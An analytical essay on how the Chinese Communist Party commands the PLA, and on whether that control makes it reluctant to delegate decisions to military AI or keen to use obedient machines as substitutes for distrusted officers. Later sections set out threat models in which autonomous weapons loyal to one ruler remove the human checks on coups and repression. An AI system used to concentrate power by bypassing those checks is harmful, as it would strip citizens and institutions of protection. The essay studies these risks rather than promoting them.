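# Communist Party control of China's military and the delegation of decisions to machines

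## How the Communist Party commands the People's Liberation Army

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, with about two million troops in its army, navy, air force and missile force. It dates from August 1927, twenty-two years before the People's Republic, and has never become a national army in the usual sense. China's constitution states that the armed forces belong to the people, but Xi Jinping, who heads both the Party and the state, speaks of the Party's "absolute leadership" over them. This principle goes back to a Party conference at Gutian in 1929, and its slogan is "the Party commands the gun".

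People who study Chinese military AI draw opposite forecasts from this fact. On the reluctance view, a Party that watches its officers so closely is unlikely to let a machine make decisions it would not leave to a colonel. Others hold the substitution view, that the Party's distrust of its officers gives it good reason to want machines that follow orders. Jaehwan Lim's *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026) offers evidence for both. PLA Daily, the PLA's official newspaper, repeatedly says that final authority lies with a human commander, but the leadership has been removing experienced commanders while spending heavily on systems that might make up for their loss. Judging between the forecasts requires knowing who makes decisions in the PLA now, because a machine can only take over a decision that somebody currently makes.

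### The chairman and the commission

Orders to fight start with the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Party's top military body, which Xi chairs. The chain runs from Xi to a Joint Operations Command Centre and then to the operations centres of five theatre commands, according to *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* (Wirth 2025), a study for the German institute SWP. Each theatre controls the ground, naval, air and conventional missile units in its area. The services are outside this chain. Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* explains that since Xi's 2015 reforms they have mainly handled planning, training and equipment.

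The Central Military Commission (CMC) has had seven seats since 2017, when it shrank from eleven and the service commanders lost theirs. The seats belong to the chairman, two vice chairmen, the defence minister, and the heads of the joint staff, political work and discipline inspection. By August 2026, purges had left only the chairman, Xi Jinping, and one vice chairman in place. Xi is also the only person who sits on both the CMC and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's innermost civilian leadership, so Party control at this level is close to control by one man.

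The Chairman Responsibility System makes this official. The CMC's Political Work Department explained the system in a 2020 interview, given when new regulations on Party-building in the military came out and translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The chairman answers for all of the CMC's work, commands the armed forces, and decides every major question of defence and military development. Sinocism's *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* notes that the state constitution has contained the rule since 1982, but the Party's charter left it out until 2017. China has a Party CMC and a state CMC, and a new leader need not take over both on the same day, so the omission left some doubt about who would command if a crisis came during a handover. Xi's revision of the charter removed that doubt.

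It is harder to say how much the system adds in practice. Mulvenon (2022), in testimony to a US congressional commission, quoted a Chinese commentary that called carrying out the system the most important part of "safeguarding the core", meaning Xi. This makes the system sound like a test of loyalty. Jaehwan Lim (2024), in *Solving What Principal-Agent Problem?*, counted the phrase in more than a hundred political work documents after 2014 and thinks it may be largely rhetorical, in that it need not strengthen the Party as an institution. He argues more broadly that Xi's reforms addressed an old complaint, that the Party had given the generals too much authority, by breaking up the powerful departments they ran. But he finds little progress in oversight of the military, because the Party committees and political commissars that carry it out have stayed largely as they were.

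### Committees and commissars

Below the CMC, leadership is collective. Every unit from the regiment upwards has a Party committee, a battalion has a smaller "grassroots" committee, and a company has a Party branch. The fullest recent description in English is *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?* (2026) by Yuhan Lim, a major in the Singapore Army. Within each committee, he writes, a standing committee of about five or six leading members runs the unit from day to day. The political commissar is usually its secretary and the commander its deputy secretary, but according to *PLA as Party Army* (2023), a commander sometimes holds the secretary's post because he is more senior. The full committees vary in size because the 2020 regulations dropped fixed quotas, on the ground that units at the same level now differ too much.

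The standing committee decides what the regulations call "major issues" (重大问题). Yuhan Lim, drawing on Benson and Yang's *Party on the Bridge*, a 2020 report on commissars in the Chinese navy, lists military affairs, political work, personnel readiness and logistics under that heading. Much of this work concerns running an organisation in peacetime. According to CMSI, a research institute at the US Naval War College, the navy's top committee directs personnel, training, procurement, logistics, money and modernisation. This gives the committee great power over officers' careers and budgets, but it does not mean the committee can run a battle.

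Once the committee has decided, the commander and the commissar carry out the decision as equals, with the commander responsible for military matters and the commissar for political ones. This is called dual command. The Strategist's *How China commands its 'people's army'* (2023) gives the official formula, in which the heads of a unit divide responsibility under the "unified collective leadership" of the committee. The two parts of that formula are in tension, and 陳, in *從中共新修訂「政工條例」*, a Taiwanese analysis of the 2003 regulations, expected the revision to sharpen the contradiction between the committee's unity and the leaders' separate duties. The PLA has still kept dual command since its founding, except for a short break in the late 1930s, which Mao ended when disloyalty rose. The Soviet army, from which the PLA took the commissar, later settled on one-man command.

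The commissar is responsible for political work, which covers ideological education, Party discipline, the vetting and promotion of personnel, and morale. (Only units at regiment level and above have commissars; battalions have political directors and companies have political instructors.) In Western armies, sergeants and chaplains do some of this work. Political work also includes the psychological, media and legal campaigns that political officers run against the enemy. Wirth reports that studying Xi's thought alone takes up 20 to 40 per cent of working hours, depending on the post.

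Sources disagree about how much power a commissar has over the commander he serves beside. Yuhan Lim writes that the commissar gives the commander's superior his view of the commander's performance. According to an American army paper, *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), the commissar contributes nothing specific to the evaluation but does report on the commander's loyalty and adherence to Party policy. The difference may matter little to the commander, because in either case the colleague who shares his command also reports on him through a separate chain.

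Military and Party roles overlap, however. Commanders are Party members and sit on the committee. Commissars are uniformed officers, many of whom began in command posts, and some return to command. Yuhan Lim notes that five of the air force's past commissars had previously held senior commands and three later commanded the whole service. When Chinese and Vietnamese ships fought at Johnson South Reef in 1988, the commissar of the frigate *Yingtan* took over from the captain and directed the action. The Party has recently pushed political officers further into military work. Tang (2025), in *CMC Reshapes PLA Political Work System*, examined eight case studies that accompanied new rules for these officers. In five of them, the officers took part in or led front-line training and operations.

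### One strike order, step by step

The following hypothetical example, based on the rules as these authors report them, shows what this means for a decision under time pressure.

A theatre command orders a brigade to destroy an enemy missile launcher that a drone has found at the edge of a wood. The launcher is mobile and may stay there for six hours or for one.

A PLA brigade's staff drafts a plan. According to the American army paper, the Party committee then reviews the draft, the political officer approves it on the Party's behalf, and the commander gives the final approval. In an American brigade, the draft would go to the commander, who would approve it or send it back.

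Someone has to judge whether the strike is a "major issue", and there is no public threshold for this. The regulations on political work were last revised in 2021, and *解讀共軍2021年修頒「政工條例」* (陳 and 莊, 2021), an analysis by two Taiwanese officers, points out that the PLA did not publish the full text. A first strike, or one that risks many civilians or a wider war, would probably go before the committee, while the choice of which battery fires first probably would not. Much of ordinary combat falls between these cases, and outsiders can only guess which of those decisions the committee would take up.

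If it does count, the standing committee meets to discuss the plan and vote. The commissar is its secretary, the commander is deputy secretary, and the three or four other members are typically their deputies. Both leaders are supposed to treat the vote as final. But the American army paper also says that major decisions require consensus between commander and commissar, and Air University's *PLA Organization and Command Culture* describes the whole committee as working by consensus, even in combat. If so, one determined member can delay a decision that a vote should otherwise settle. Yuhan Lim summarises critics who complain that nobody has clear authority to break a deadlock between the two leaders.

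The committee approves the strike, and the commander gives the fire orders. The commissar talks to the crews, oversees discipline and prepares the public and legal case for the strike.

Then, forty minutes later, the launcher drives off.

Under the emergency exception, a PLA commander may decide alone when there is no time to consult, provided that he reports to the Party committee afterwards. According to the American army paper, the political officer has the same right, but the paper cites a Chinese military encyclopaedia of the 1990s, so the present wording may differ. The commander can therefore fire at the launcher's new position, but the committee will review the shot and he will have to justify it. Yuhan Lim considers the definition of an emergency vague enough to hinder a smooth change from two leaders to one.

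The exception lets the commander act quickly, but he bears the risk. If the launcher has stopped beside a school, he must explain the result of the strike to a committee whose secretary reports on his loyalty, so a cautious commander might telephone the committee first. The committee could have made the exception unnecessary by wording its original decision more broadly, approving a strike on this launcher anywhere within a given area until nightfall. Outsiders can't easily learn how often PLA committees word their decisions this way, but it matters a good deal for the use of machines, because an autonomous weapon would need a similar kind of approval.

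### Practice, and the comparison with a single commander

None of this has been tested in a modern war, and the peacetime evidence is mixed. Yuhan Lim notes that some scholars think commissars have always ranked below commanders in practice. Commanders, they argue, outnumber commissars on the committees and gained influence as the Party began modernising its forces. Lim calls the evidence uncertain. As an illustration, he cites *Operation Red Sea*, a 2018 feature film that the Chinese navy co-produced. In one scene, a commissar takes a ship's captain aside, reminds him of the political importance of keeping rescued civilians safe, and leaves the decision to him. The scene shows how the navy would like the relationship to look.

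*Blue Water Command*, a study of authority on Chinese warships, finds that until very recently commanding officers did not have ultimate authority over their own ships on important missions. The navy began moving towards giving them that authority as its ships went further from home. On submarines, which on patrol are about as far out of Beijing's reach as a unit can get, the PLA instead responded by putting more supervisors aboard. Jamestown Foundation's *Trust, Confidence, and Competency in PLA Navy Submarine Command* reports that officers from headquarters sailed on every boat on long-distance deployment to "strengthen leadership", and that one nuclear-powered attack submarine, on a patrol some time before May 2015, carried a temporary Party committee with an extra "at-sea commander" alongside the boat's own commander and commissar.

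The contrast with Western practice is sharpest at sea. According to the blog Naval Gazing's 2024 review of Benson and Yang's report, an American captain alone commands everything aboard, from the watch rota to the use of weapons, and is solely responsible for it. The US Army also uses mission command, in which a superior gives a subordinate an aim and lets him choose how to reach it. In the launcher example, an American brigade commander ordered to stop launches from that valley would not need permission to chase the vehicle down the road.

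The PLA's Academy of Military Sciences has published work on mission command, and Wirth reads Chinese doctrine as calling for something like it because joint operations move too fast for anything else. He also thinks that the concentration of power in Xi's hands works against it, because officers at each level pass responsibility upwards rather than take it. Yuhan Lim defends the committee system against part of this charge. He argues that most military decisions are not urgent, that Western commanders also consult staffs, lawyers and diplomats before they act, and that a slower decision may be better if the politics have been thought through. His defence covers the planning of the strike well enough, but it is weaker for the moment when the launcher drives off, because the outcome then depends on how free the commander feels to use the exception.

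Technology could relieve this pressure by supporting either local decisions or central control. Wirth observes that the networks needed for joint warfare should let commanders at all levels decide faster and also give the leadership more control over operations that are wider and quicker than before. The same data link that shows a brigade commander the moving launcher can also show it to the theatre command and Beijing.

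### What it would mean to delegate to a machine

Delegation here means letting a system make a decision without a human approving that particular case. Only some Chinese military AI systems do this, and the launcher example shows how they differ from the rest.

Suppose first that the brigade has software that searches the drone video, finds the launcher again and ranks three ways of hitting it. This is a decision-support system, which sorts information and proposes options for a human to choose from. Strictly speaking, the brigade has delegated nothing. Under pressure, the difference between supporting a decision and making it becomes less clear, because a commander with ninety seconds and no other view of the valley may well approve whichever option is ranked first, and his approval then does little to check the software's choice.

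Now suppose the brigade launches a munition that can circle for an hour and is programmed to dive on anything that matches a description of the launcher. The weapon itself selects and engages the target. People chose the area, the hour and the description, but nobody approves the individual strike.

A system that directs units would take over larger decisions, which a commander and his staff now make under a plan that the committee has approved. It would respond to the launcher's escape by shifting a battalion, sending the drones elsewhere and handing the target to a neighbouring brigade. The PLA has experimented with such a system in simulation. In *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, Chen describes a virtual commander at a college of the National Defence University in Shijiazhuang. It has supreme command in large computer war games, and its makers confine it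 to the laboratory. Chen writes that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces.

Military writers usually say that a human in these arrangements is in the loop if he must approve each action, on the loop if the system acts by itself but he can intervene, and out of the loop if he has no part in it once the system is running. Jaehwan Lim found that PLA Daily uses the same three terms and writes of commanders who delegate limited autonomy while keeping the authority to intervene. The newspaper's insistence on human authority is therefore a weaker commitment than the phrase "the commander decides" suggests, because it is compatible with a weapon that fires without human approval, as long as someone could have stopped it.

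The PLA also faces the question of which human should exercise control, which hardly arises in an army with a single commander. A Party committee cannot be in the loop, or even on it, for a weapon that acts within seconds. It can only vote beforehand on where, when and against what the weapon may be used, or review the result afterwards, as it does when a commander has used the emergency exception. A commander acting alone, however, could meet every requirement set out in PLA Daily. Party control therefore constrains some kinds of military AI more than others. Advisory software leaves the committee's vote in place and might even give members time to hold one. With an autonomous weapon, Party control depends more on what the committee approved in advance. A system that directs units would conflict most clearly with the Party's rules, because it would compete with the commander, commissar and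 committee together.

Metcalf argues in *The PRC considers military AI ethics* that because the Party controls the PLA directly, the PLA's definition of military ethics is fundamentally political. Whether an autonomous system deserves trust therefore depends partly on the Party's interests, and engineers cannot answer that question alone.

The PLA uses the term intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) for a future in which AI runs through weapons, intelligence and command. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* places intelligentization third in the official sequence of modernisation, after mechanization and informatization (the use of information technology in command and precision strikes). Xi told the PLA in 2017 to speed up intelligentization. But the 2019 defence white paper put intelligentized war only "on the horizon", and in 2025 Wirth did not think the term had yet become an established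 formula of Chinese strategy.

### Distrust of loyalty and distrust of competence

Both forecasts about the PLA and AI depend on the claim that the Party does not trust its officers. This can mean either that the Party doubts they will obey it or that it doubts they can fight well.

There is public evidence of both worries, about officers' loyalty and about their competence. A 2021 article in PLA Daily told Party organisations to use political discipline as a hard measure of loyalty, vet officers' loyalty more strictly and hold regular "political check-ups". The Chinese military press had also complained for years of the "five incapables": commanders who could not assess a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make a timely decision, deploy their troops properly or cope with the unexpected. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025)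 links the PLA's interest in AI to the worry about competence, and describes war-gaming software and predictive models as a substitute for the combat experience that its officers lack.

The Party would need different machines to address its doubts about officers' loyalty and its doubts about their competence. If a gifted general might refuse an order in a crisis, better planning software wouldn't solve the problem, and may make things worse if it makes him more effective. The Party would want some way to act without him. A devoted brigade commander who freezes when the launcher drives off needs quick advice, and the Party has no political reason to keep it from him. Anyone who uses the Party's distrust of its officers to make a prediction about AI therefore has to specify which kind of distrust and which use of AI they mean.

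Political scientists would treat both as examples of the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone to act for you when their aims differ from yours and you can't see everything they do. Jaehwan Lim's 2024 paper describes a ruler's possible remedies: delegating less, choosing agents more carefully, setting one service against another, or installing a monitor who can raise the alarm or block a decision. The commissar and the committee are monitors of the strongest kind, able to block decisions. Lim notes that such monitors can make an army less effective and may collude with the people they watch. These remedies address disobedience but are of little use against incompetence, partly because incompetence is so hard to see in advance. Armies can train, but Lim notes, following the American scholar Peter Feaver, that no exercise reliably reproduces combat against an enemy who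 is trying to win.

Wirth raises the possibility that, in a crisis, troops who have lost confidence in their ability to fight might become less loyal to the leadership that sends them.

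## The view that Party control makes the PLA reluctant to delegate

Analysts who expect the Party to limit the decisions it delegates to machines give several reasons, and rebutting one often doesn't rebut the others. Some concern how slowly the PLA makes decisions and how little freedom it gives junior officers. Others concern what the Party can do to a person but not to a program, and what an officer risks when a program acts in his name.

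### Committee time and machine time

The speed argument is that committees deliberate more slowly than machines act. Larry Wortzel, a retired American army colonel who served two tours as a military attaché in China, makes it in the American Foreign Policy Council's journal *Defense Dossier* (2024). He argues that AI systems increasingly call for quick, decentralised responses, but that a PLA commander shares his authority with a commissar. Commanders are afraid to act before the commissar has approved, and a conflict between the two can slow a decision or paralyse the unit's leadership. Faster machines would lose more of their advantage to these delays.

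Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) describe the same friction in *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future ...*, a summary of their longer study for the think tank RAND. They argue that even if Beijing gave its officers all the freedom that military reformers want, dual command would slow decisions, and the PLA's tendency to micromanage might leave front-line units with autonomy in name only.

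These claims are reasons to think that the PLA would use fast systems badly, but they don't show that it would refuse to use them. They imply reluctance only if the Party, seeing the mismatch, would slow the machine down to the committee's pace. The Party might instead use the machine to speed up the committee, or to avoid consulting it. According to *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities*, the PLA is already examining AI as a way to streamline decisions. Wortzel himself reports that about a third of the articles in a 2024 issue of *China Military Science*, the PLA's leading strategy journal, were about AI-controlled "kill chains", the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it.

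Slow adoption of AI wouldn't settle whether this view is right either, because an army with poor networks will adopt AI slowly whoever commands it. Wortzel told The Washington Times (2025) that the PLA's use of AI so far is "spotty", and he mentioned this alongside the problem of dual command. But he also cites a Chinese military scholar, Chen Yanbiao, who calls the PLA "somewhat backward" in the networked systems that AI warfare needs.

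The speed argument also applies to fewer decisions than it seems to. The emergency exception already lets commanders make the most urgent decisions alone, at least in theory, according to an article in War on the Rocks. That leaves decisions important enough to go to the committee but too urgent to wait for it. There may be many of these in a war, but they are unlikely to include which of two trucks a munition should hit.

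### Discretion for officers and for software

The discretion argument is that if the PLA will not trust a battalion commander to decide how to carry out an order, it seems unlikely to trust software to do so.

Wortzel (2024), in *The PLA and Mission Command*, gives the fullest account of the premise. Mission command goes back to Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century Prussian chief of staff, who saw that one central commander could no longer direct a large army. The German army adopted it in its regulations in 1888. Wortzel thinks PLA practice could not be more different, because study groups isolate soldiers who resist the Party's view and self-criticism sessions require them to confess their deviations. He writes that when Xi asks the PLA to innovate, Xi means in science and weapons, not in carrying out orders.

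The caution of Chinese reformers supports Wortzel's view. In 2022 four PLA officers published an article in *China Military Science* on the American version of mission command, implying that the PLA should study it and perhaps adopt it. They quoted Engels and Mao, borrowed Xi's own phrases about initiative, and argued that mission command reflects confidence in Marxist dialectical reasoning. Wortzel thinks they did this to protect themselves from political criticism. But the journal printed the article, and he infers that some senior officers think dual command may need to be reconsidered.

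Wirth places the obstacle higher up, in defence policy, which he considers more personal under Xi than at any time since Mao. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues see the same tension but expect the PLA to adopt mission command, though unevenly and incompletely. According to Defense News' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025), which describes the full RAND study, mission command is already appearing in special forces and on warships in distant waters. Nuclear, space and cyber forces would probably stay under tight control even if the PLA went further. *China's Command Revolution*, a doctoral dissertation, challenges the premise more broadly, arguing that the PLA's recent reforms call for a re-evaluation of the common view that it is highly centralised and inflexible.

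Even if Party control does make the PLA reluctant to delegate to officers, it is doubtful that this reluctance extends to software. Wortzel's own conclusion goes against it, since he forecasts an army that relies more on machines because it distrusts initiative. He writes that in Xi's vision, automation and AI help with decisions and weapon control, so officers and soldiers no longer need the flexibility to interpret a commander's intent. They follow centrally directed orders and depend on automated decision-making. He does expect this to cause conflict with the commissar system and with officers who would prefer mission command.

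This makes sense if the software comes from the centre, because a headquarters that writes one set of instructions and installs it in every brigade reduces the number of people who exercise judgement. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues describe a related practice, "skip-echelon command", in which senior leaders bypass intermediate headquarters and send orders directly to lower units. Software could make that easier. The discretion argument therefore applies best to a system that must infer what its superiors would want in a situation they did not foresee, because officers must do the same under mission command.

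### Conviction, punishment and blame

The Party controls the PLA by influencing its people. Political commissars have power over officers' careers and, as Wortzel notes, keep dossiers on everyone's political reliability. An officer may obey because he believes in the Party, which study sessions encourage, or because he wants to protect his career. These methods do not work on a program, which cannot be persuaded by a study session or deterred by a bad report.

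The idea has some support in PLA tradition. One of the lines the four officers took from Engels attributes victory to people's will and bravery rather than to weapons. In PLA Daily, however, the usual objection is about responsibility. Jaehwan Lim cites a 2025 article arguing that AI cannot settle who holds command authority, because only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. The political objection, that a machine is unfit to decide because it has no loyalty to the Party, has to be inferred from accounts like Wortzel's of how the PLA disciplines its members.

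Another objection is that engineers can test, restrict and rewrite a program, which gives them more control over it than a commissar has over a colonel. The Party can also still punish the people who built the program, approved it or switched it on. Having no one to punish becomes a serious problem only when so many people contributed to the result that none of them clearly caused it.

The blame argument holds that fear of punishment gives those people a reason to be cautious. Air University's *Officer and Enlisted Quality Comparison in the US and PLA* describes the rule on consultation more strictly than other sources do. Neither the commander nor the political officer may decide alone, and if they fail to consult each other, someone may report them to the Party committee, which can review the decision. On this account, the rule leaves the commander unable to show initiative. This is consistent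 with Wirth's finding that responsibility moves upwards at every level of the hierarchy.

If the brigade commander hunting the missile launcher fires a munition that picks its own target, and it hits a school bus, he can't say that a lieutenant disobeyed him. He has read in PLA Daily for years that the responsibility is his, and the colleague who reports on his loyalty will be at the review. So he may well prefer a slower weapon that lets him see the target first, or he may ask a higher headquarters to approve the launch so that the blame is shared.

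This reluctance doesn't depend on what Xi wants. The leadership could buy autonomous weapons in quantity and order brigades to train with them, and frightened officers could still keep a human approving every shot. With advisory software, the same fear may instead make officers defer to the machine. A commander who rejects an officially approved system's top-ranked option and then loses a battery of guns has a harder time at the review than one who followed the advice. Both effects are inferences from how the PLA treats its officers, since nobody outside has watched PLA commanders make the choice.

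### What PLA Daily prints about commanders and AI

The best public evidence on the PLA's stated position comes from its newspaper. Lim searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. He searched the full text for Chinese terms on these subjects, then identified particular claims using combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. He counted an article as upholding the commander's authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human rather than a machine. Typical wordings were "the commander decides" and "human-in-the-loop".

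Lim found 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025. He says the newspaper has insisted more often on a human at the end of the chain as it has written more about intelligent warfare.

That is true of the totals, but most of the rise comes from the growth in coverage. Articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, a factor of about 2.6. Articles making the point rose from 4.7 per cent of this coverage in 2018 (45 articles) to 6.1 per cent in 2025 (153 articles). If the share had stayed at 4.7 per cent, there would have been about 117 in 2025. So roughly 72 of the 108 additional articles reflect the larger volume of writing on AI, and roughly 36 reflect a greater readiness to make the point.

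Articles that link AI to command are a closer comparison, since an article about drone maintenance has little reason to discuss who makes decisions. Lim reports that this group roughly tripled. Tripling 45 gives 135, only 18 articles short of the actual count, and because the tripling is approximate, the true change in emphasis could be close to zero. The figures show that the PLA kept repeating a position as its interest in AI grew, but not that it was becoming more anxious about it.

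| | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Articles asserting the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Assertions as a share of AI articles | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

The reasons PLA Daily gives are harder to reconcile with the reluctance view. Lim finds that articles defending human command refer to the commander, the battlefield and the chain of command well over 20 times as often as to Party leadership or political control. If Party control were the main reason for keeping machines out of command, one might expect the Party's own military newspaper to mention it more often. An army without commissars could make the same arguments about responsibility, and the American military, which no party controls, also has rules on human judgement over the use of force.

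Lim warns against reading too much into the ratio. Professional responsibility and Party control overlap in the PLA, so an argument made in operational language can serve a political purpose. It might also protect the officers who make it. By saying that commanders are indispensable, they defend the standing of their profession against algorithms, and perhaps against political interference too. In that case, the resistance to machines in the newspaper would come from the people the Party supervises rather than from the Party itself.

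Lim says his counts measure how often PLA Daily frames an issue in a certain way and are no substitute for a close reading of each article. The newspaper is the organ of the CMC and prints nothing without authorisation, so its articles cannot show what officers privately believe. Lim takes its long insistence on human authority as evidence of institutional commitment, but he does not claim that the institution is sincere. He also does not think this commitment binds Xi. He suspects that Xi is betting on AI anyway, with data that frightened officers may have falsified.

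An earlier study of the same newspaper gives a less uniform picture. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, surveyed every article on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023, about 370 in all. Of these, 132 discussed the military use of AI, including 40 on its use in military decisions and 27 on unmanned weapons.

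Many of the writers warned that unmanned weapons might escape control, that biased training data might cause malfunctions, and that a machine might start a war by accident. Some feared that operations would move faster than political leaders could decide, so that a crisis would escalate before anyone could stop it. Wortzel is also concerned with speed, but he worries that politics will slow the machines. A Party that takes seriously the danger of machines outpacing its leaders has a good reason to hold back from delegating, though any government would have the same reason.

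In other articles in Takagi's sample, writers looked forward to handing decisions to AI. They described this happening in phases. AI would first improve human decisions, for instance by finding historical battles that resemble the present one. Later it would generate whole operational plans from a commander's guidance, and eventually it would dominate decision-making from planning to combat. Some writers thought AI had a good chance of surpassing most commanders, and that in time only another AI could defeat it.

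Lim was counting affirmations of human authority, so his count would miss this optimism. Takagi's reading includes it, but covers a single year, and he does not say how many articles took each side. Together, the two studies suggest that PLA Daily upholds the commander's authority as the official position but still publishes theorists who expect that authority to lapse. Several of the sceptical articles based their case on the limits of present technology. One argued that humans will rule the battlefield until the "technological singularity", the supposed point when AI surpasses human intelligence. Objections of this kind weaken as AI improves, which would not be true of an objection based on the Party's right to command.

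### Approval in advance

The best reply to the reluctance view accepts that the Party wants control but denies that delegation would reduce it. A Party committee can approve rules of engagement before the battle, as it could have done for the missile launcher. An officer will interpret those rules, and he may stretch them or lose his nerve. A machine that follows them exactly leaves less to discretion. If the committee has approved strikes on launchers inside a certain valley until nightfall, the munition will not chase one over the ridge, as an officer hoping for a medal might.

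Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga told Defense News that PLA advocates of mission command would offer Beijing decentralised execution along with a high level of Party control "when it matters". A machine with fixed limits might combine the two more reliably than a captain could.

The word "exactly" is the weak point in the reply, because the committee approves rules in ordinary language and engineers have to turn "enemy launcher" into shapes, heat and radar returns. The machine follows the engineers' version, which few committee members could check. Rand Waltzman, a former manager of AI programmes at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, gives a fictional example in the same issue of AFPC's journal as Wortzel's article. A missile defence system classifies objects by their radar signatures, so the enemy sends a swarm of small drones that imitate incoming missiles. The system uses up its interceptors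 on the drones, and a real missile gets through. The system has followed its rules, but nobody who approved them wanted this result. An officer's discretion is a risk to the Party, but the Party sometimes also needs it to get the result it intended.

Rules written in advance also cover only what their writers can foresee. Wortzel quotes the US Army's regulations of 1905, which told commanders to avoid detailed instructions when they could not completely forecast the circumstances. The same advice applies to a committee writing instructions for a machine. The list of likely surprises is fairly short for one weapon over one valley for an hour, but a battle can produce too many to list.

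How well the reluctance view holds therefore depends on what the PLA wants to delegate. The view gives little reason to expect restraint with decision-support software, because the Party committee can still vote and the commander still decides. Fear of blame may also make the commander rely on the software more than its designers intended. The PLA's purchasing is consistent with this lack of restraint, since *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on thousands of its procurement requests.

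With an autonomous weapon, advance approval answers most of the speed argument and reverses the discretion argument, because a narrowly programmed munition follows orders about as strictly as any subordinate could. As with an artillery shell, its lack of political conviction hardly matters. People can still be blamed, however, because the commander chooses to launch and the committee members who worded the approval share responsibility for what it allowed. The members therefore have a reason to make the area small, the time short and the description of the target hard to mistake. The PLA would then have autonomous weapons but use them under tight restrictions, and an outsider who saw only the weapons on parade could easily miss this reluctance.

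A system that directs units is different because no committee could approve its choices in advance with any precision. Moving a battalion or handing a target to a neighbouring brigade might settle a "major issue" without a vote, and the system would have to infer what its superiors wanted as the battle changed. The arguments from speed, discretion, punishment and blame all still have some force, but much depends on where the system is installed. In a brigade, it would make the local decisions that the PLA has been slow to let its officers make. In a theatre headquarters or in Beijing, it would take those decisions away from the brigades and their committees and concentrate them at the top, which a centralising leader might welcome.

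## The view that obedient machines can replace distrusted officers

The substitution view and the reluctance view both start from the Party's distrust of its officers, but they make opposite forecasts. Under the substitution view, if the Party can't rely on a colonel, it has a reason to want a machine in his place. This idea comes from a more general argument, which did not begin with China, about what keeps a ruler in power and who can remove him.

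### Why rulers need the people who carry their weapons

Rulers rely on armed people to enforce their orders, and those people can refuse, ask for more money or join the other side. In 2016 the political scientist Heather Roff asked, on the blog Duck of Minerva, what would happen if a ruler no longer needed them. Roff was interested in how an authoritarian government might use autonomous weapons at home, while most of the debate about such weapons at the time concerned wars between states.

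Roff draws on a theory of political survival by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In it, a ruler stays in office through the support of a "winning coalition", which comes from a wider "selectorate" of people with some say in who rules. He keeps the coalition's support by giving its members money, status and other goods. A ruler who governs by violence must also satisfy the people who carry it out. Roff argues that autonomous weapons could free him from this, since he would not have to give them raises or win their agreement to his policies. Combined with systems that recognise faces and track people's movements and online activity, the weapons could find and threaten opponents. He might then frighten his own coalition into supporting him, which would be cheaper than paying it.

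Roff considers two objections. The first is that the idea is science fiction, because governments consist of people and people want something in return for their support. She agrees that this has been true so far, but only because every regime has had to rely on humans, who are corruptible and fickle. The second is that people eventually rise up against constant surveillance and terror. She replies that whether they do depends on the type of regime, its income and its technology. Her replies make the failures of past dictatorships weaker evidence that automated repression would fail, but they don't establish that it would work.

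A reader's comment under Roff's post describes a version that needs much less technology, in which riot-control robots still require human operators. The ruler would still depend on people, but there would be fewer operators than there are riot police now, and digital records would show what each of them did. The operators would also be unarmed and work in a few buildings, where a small number of armed loyalists could manage them.

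*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, applies similar reasoning to whole armed forces. Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, and Forethought considers people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders a crucial check on power throughout history. Machines that could do a soldier's work and obeyed a single person would remove that check. Replacing part of the army could be enough, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units out. By the same logic, a ruler who fears a coup might need only a modest robotic force to stop one.

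For this to happen, Forethought says, AI would have to surpass top human experts in fields such as strategic planning and weapons development, control robots that fully replace soldiers, and be in wide military use. In April 2025 Forethought described these capabilities as far beyond those of existing systems, but noted that many researchers thought such AI plausible within five or ten years. It also does not expect machines to be loyal to one leader by default. It expects pressure to make them follow the law, so a head of state would have to insist that his orders came first, perhaps during a crisis when few people were checking.

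A Chinese leader would have less need to insist that military machines answer to him, because the Chairman Responsibility System already gives one man final authority over the PLA. An engineer who wrote that rule into every weapon would be applying the Party's charter. Forethought considers a command structure flawed when all of an army's machines answer to one person, and it suggests dividing control among several commanders or requiring several people to approve an order. The Party committees come closest to this idea of shared approval, but they exist to keep the army obedient to the Party and were never meant to protect anyone from the chairman.

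### What the PLA has asked companies to build

The evidence that China is moving this way comes mostly from procurement. Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. These public notices invite companies to bid for a contract, and the PLA aims them especially at firms that haven't worked for it before.

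The researchers searched a larger collection of procurement documents for AI keywords and used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to help judge which documents were related to AI. They excluded medical systems but included anything that might involve AI software, hardware that might run it, or the collection and labelling of data, so the 9,000 requests include virtual reality equipment and factory automation. The model then translated every request into English and extracted the main details. The researchers read a large subset themselves, consulted the Chinese originals, and concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. They left most of the robots and autonomous vehicles for later papers.

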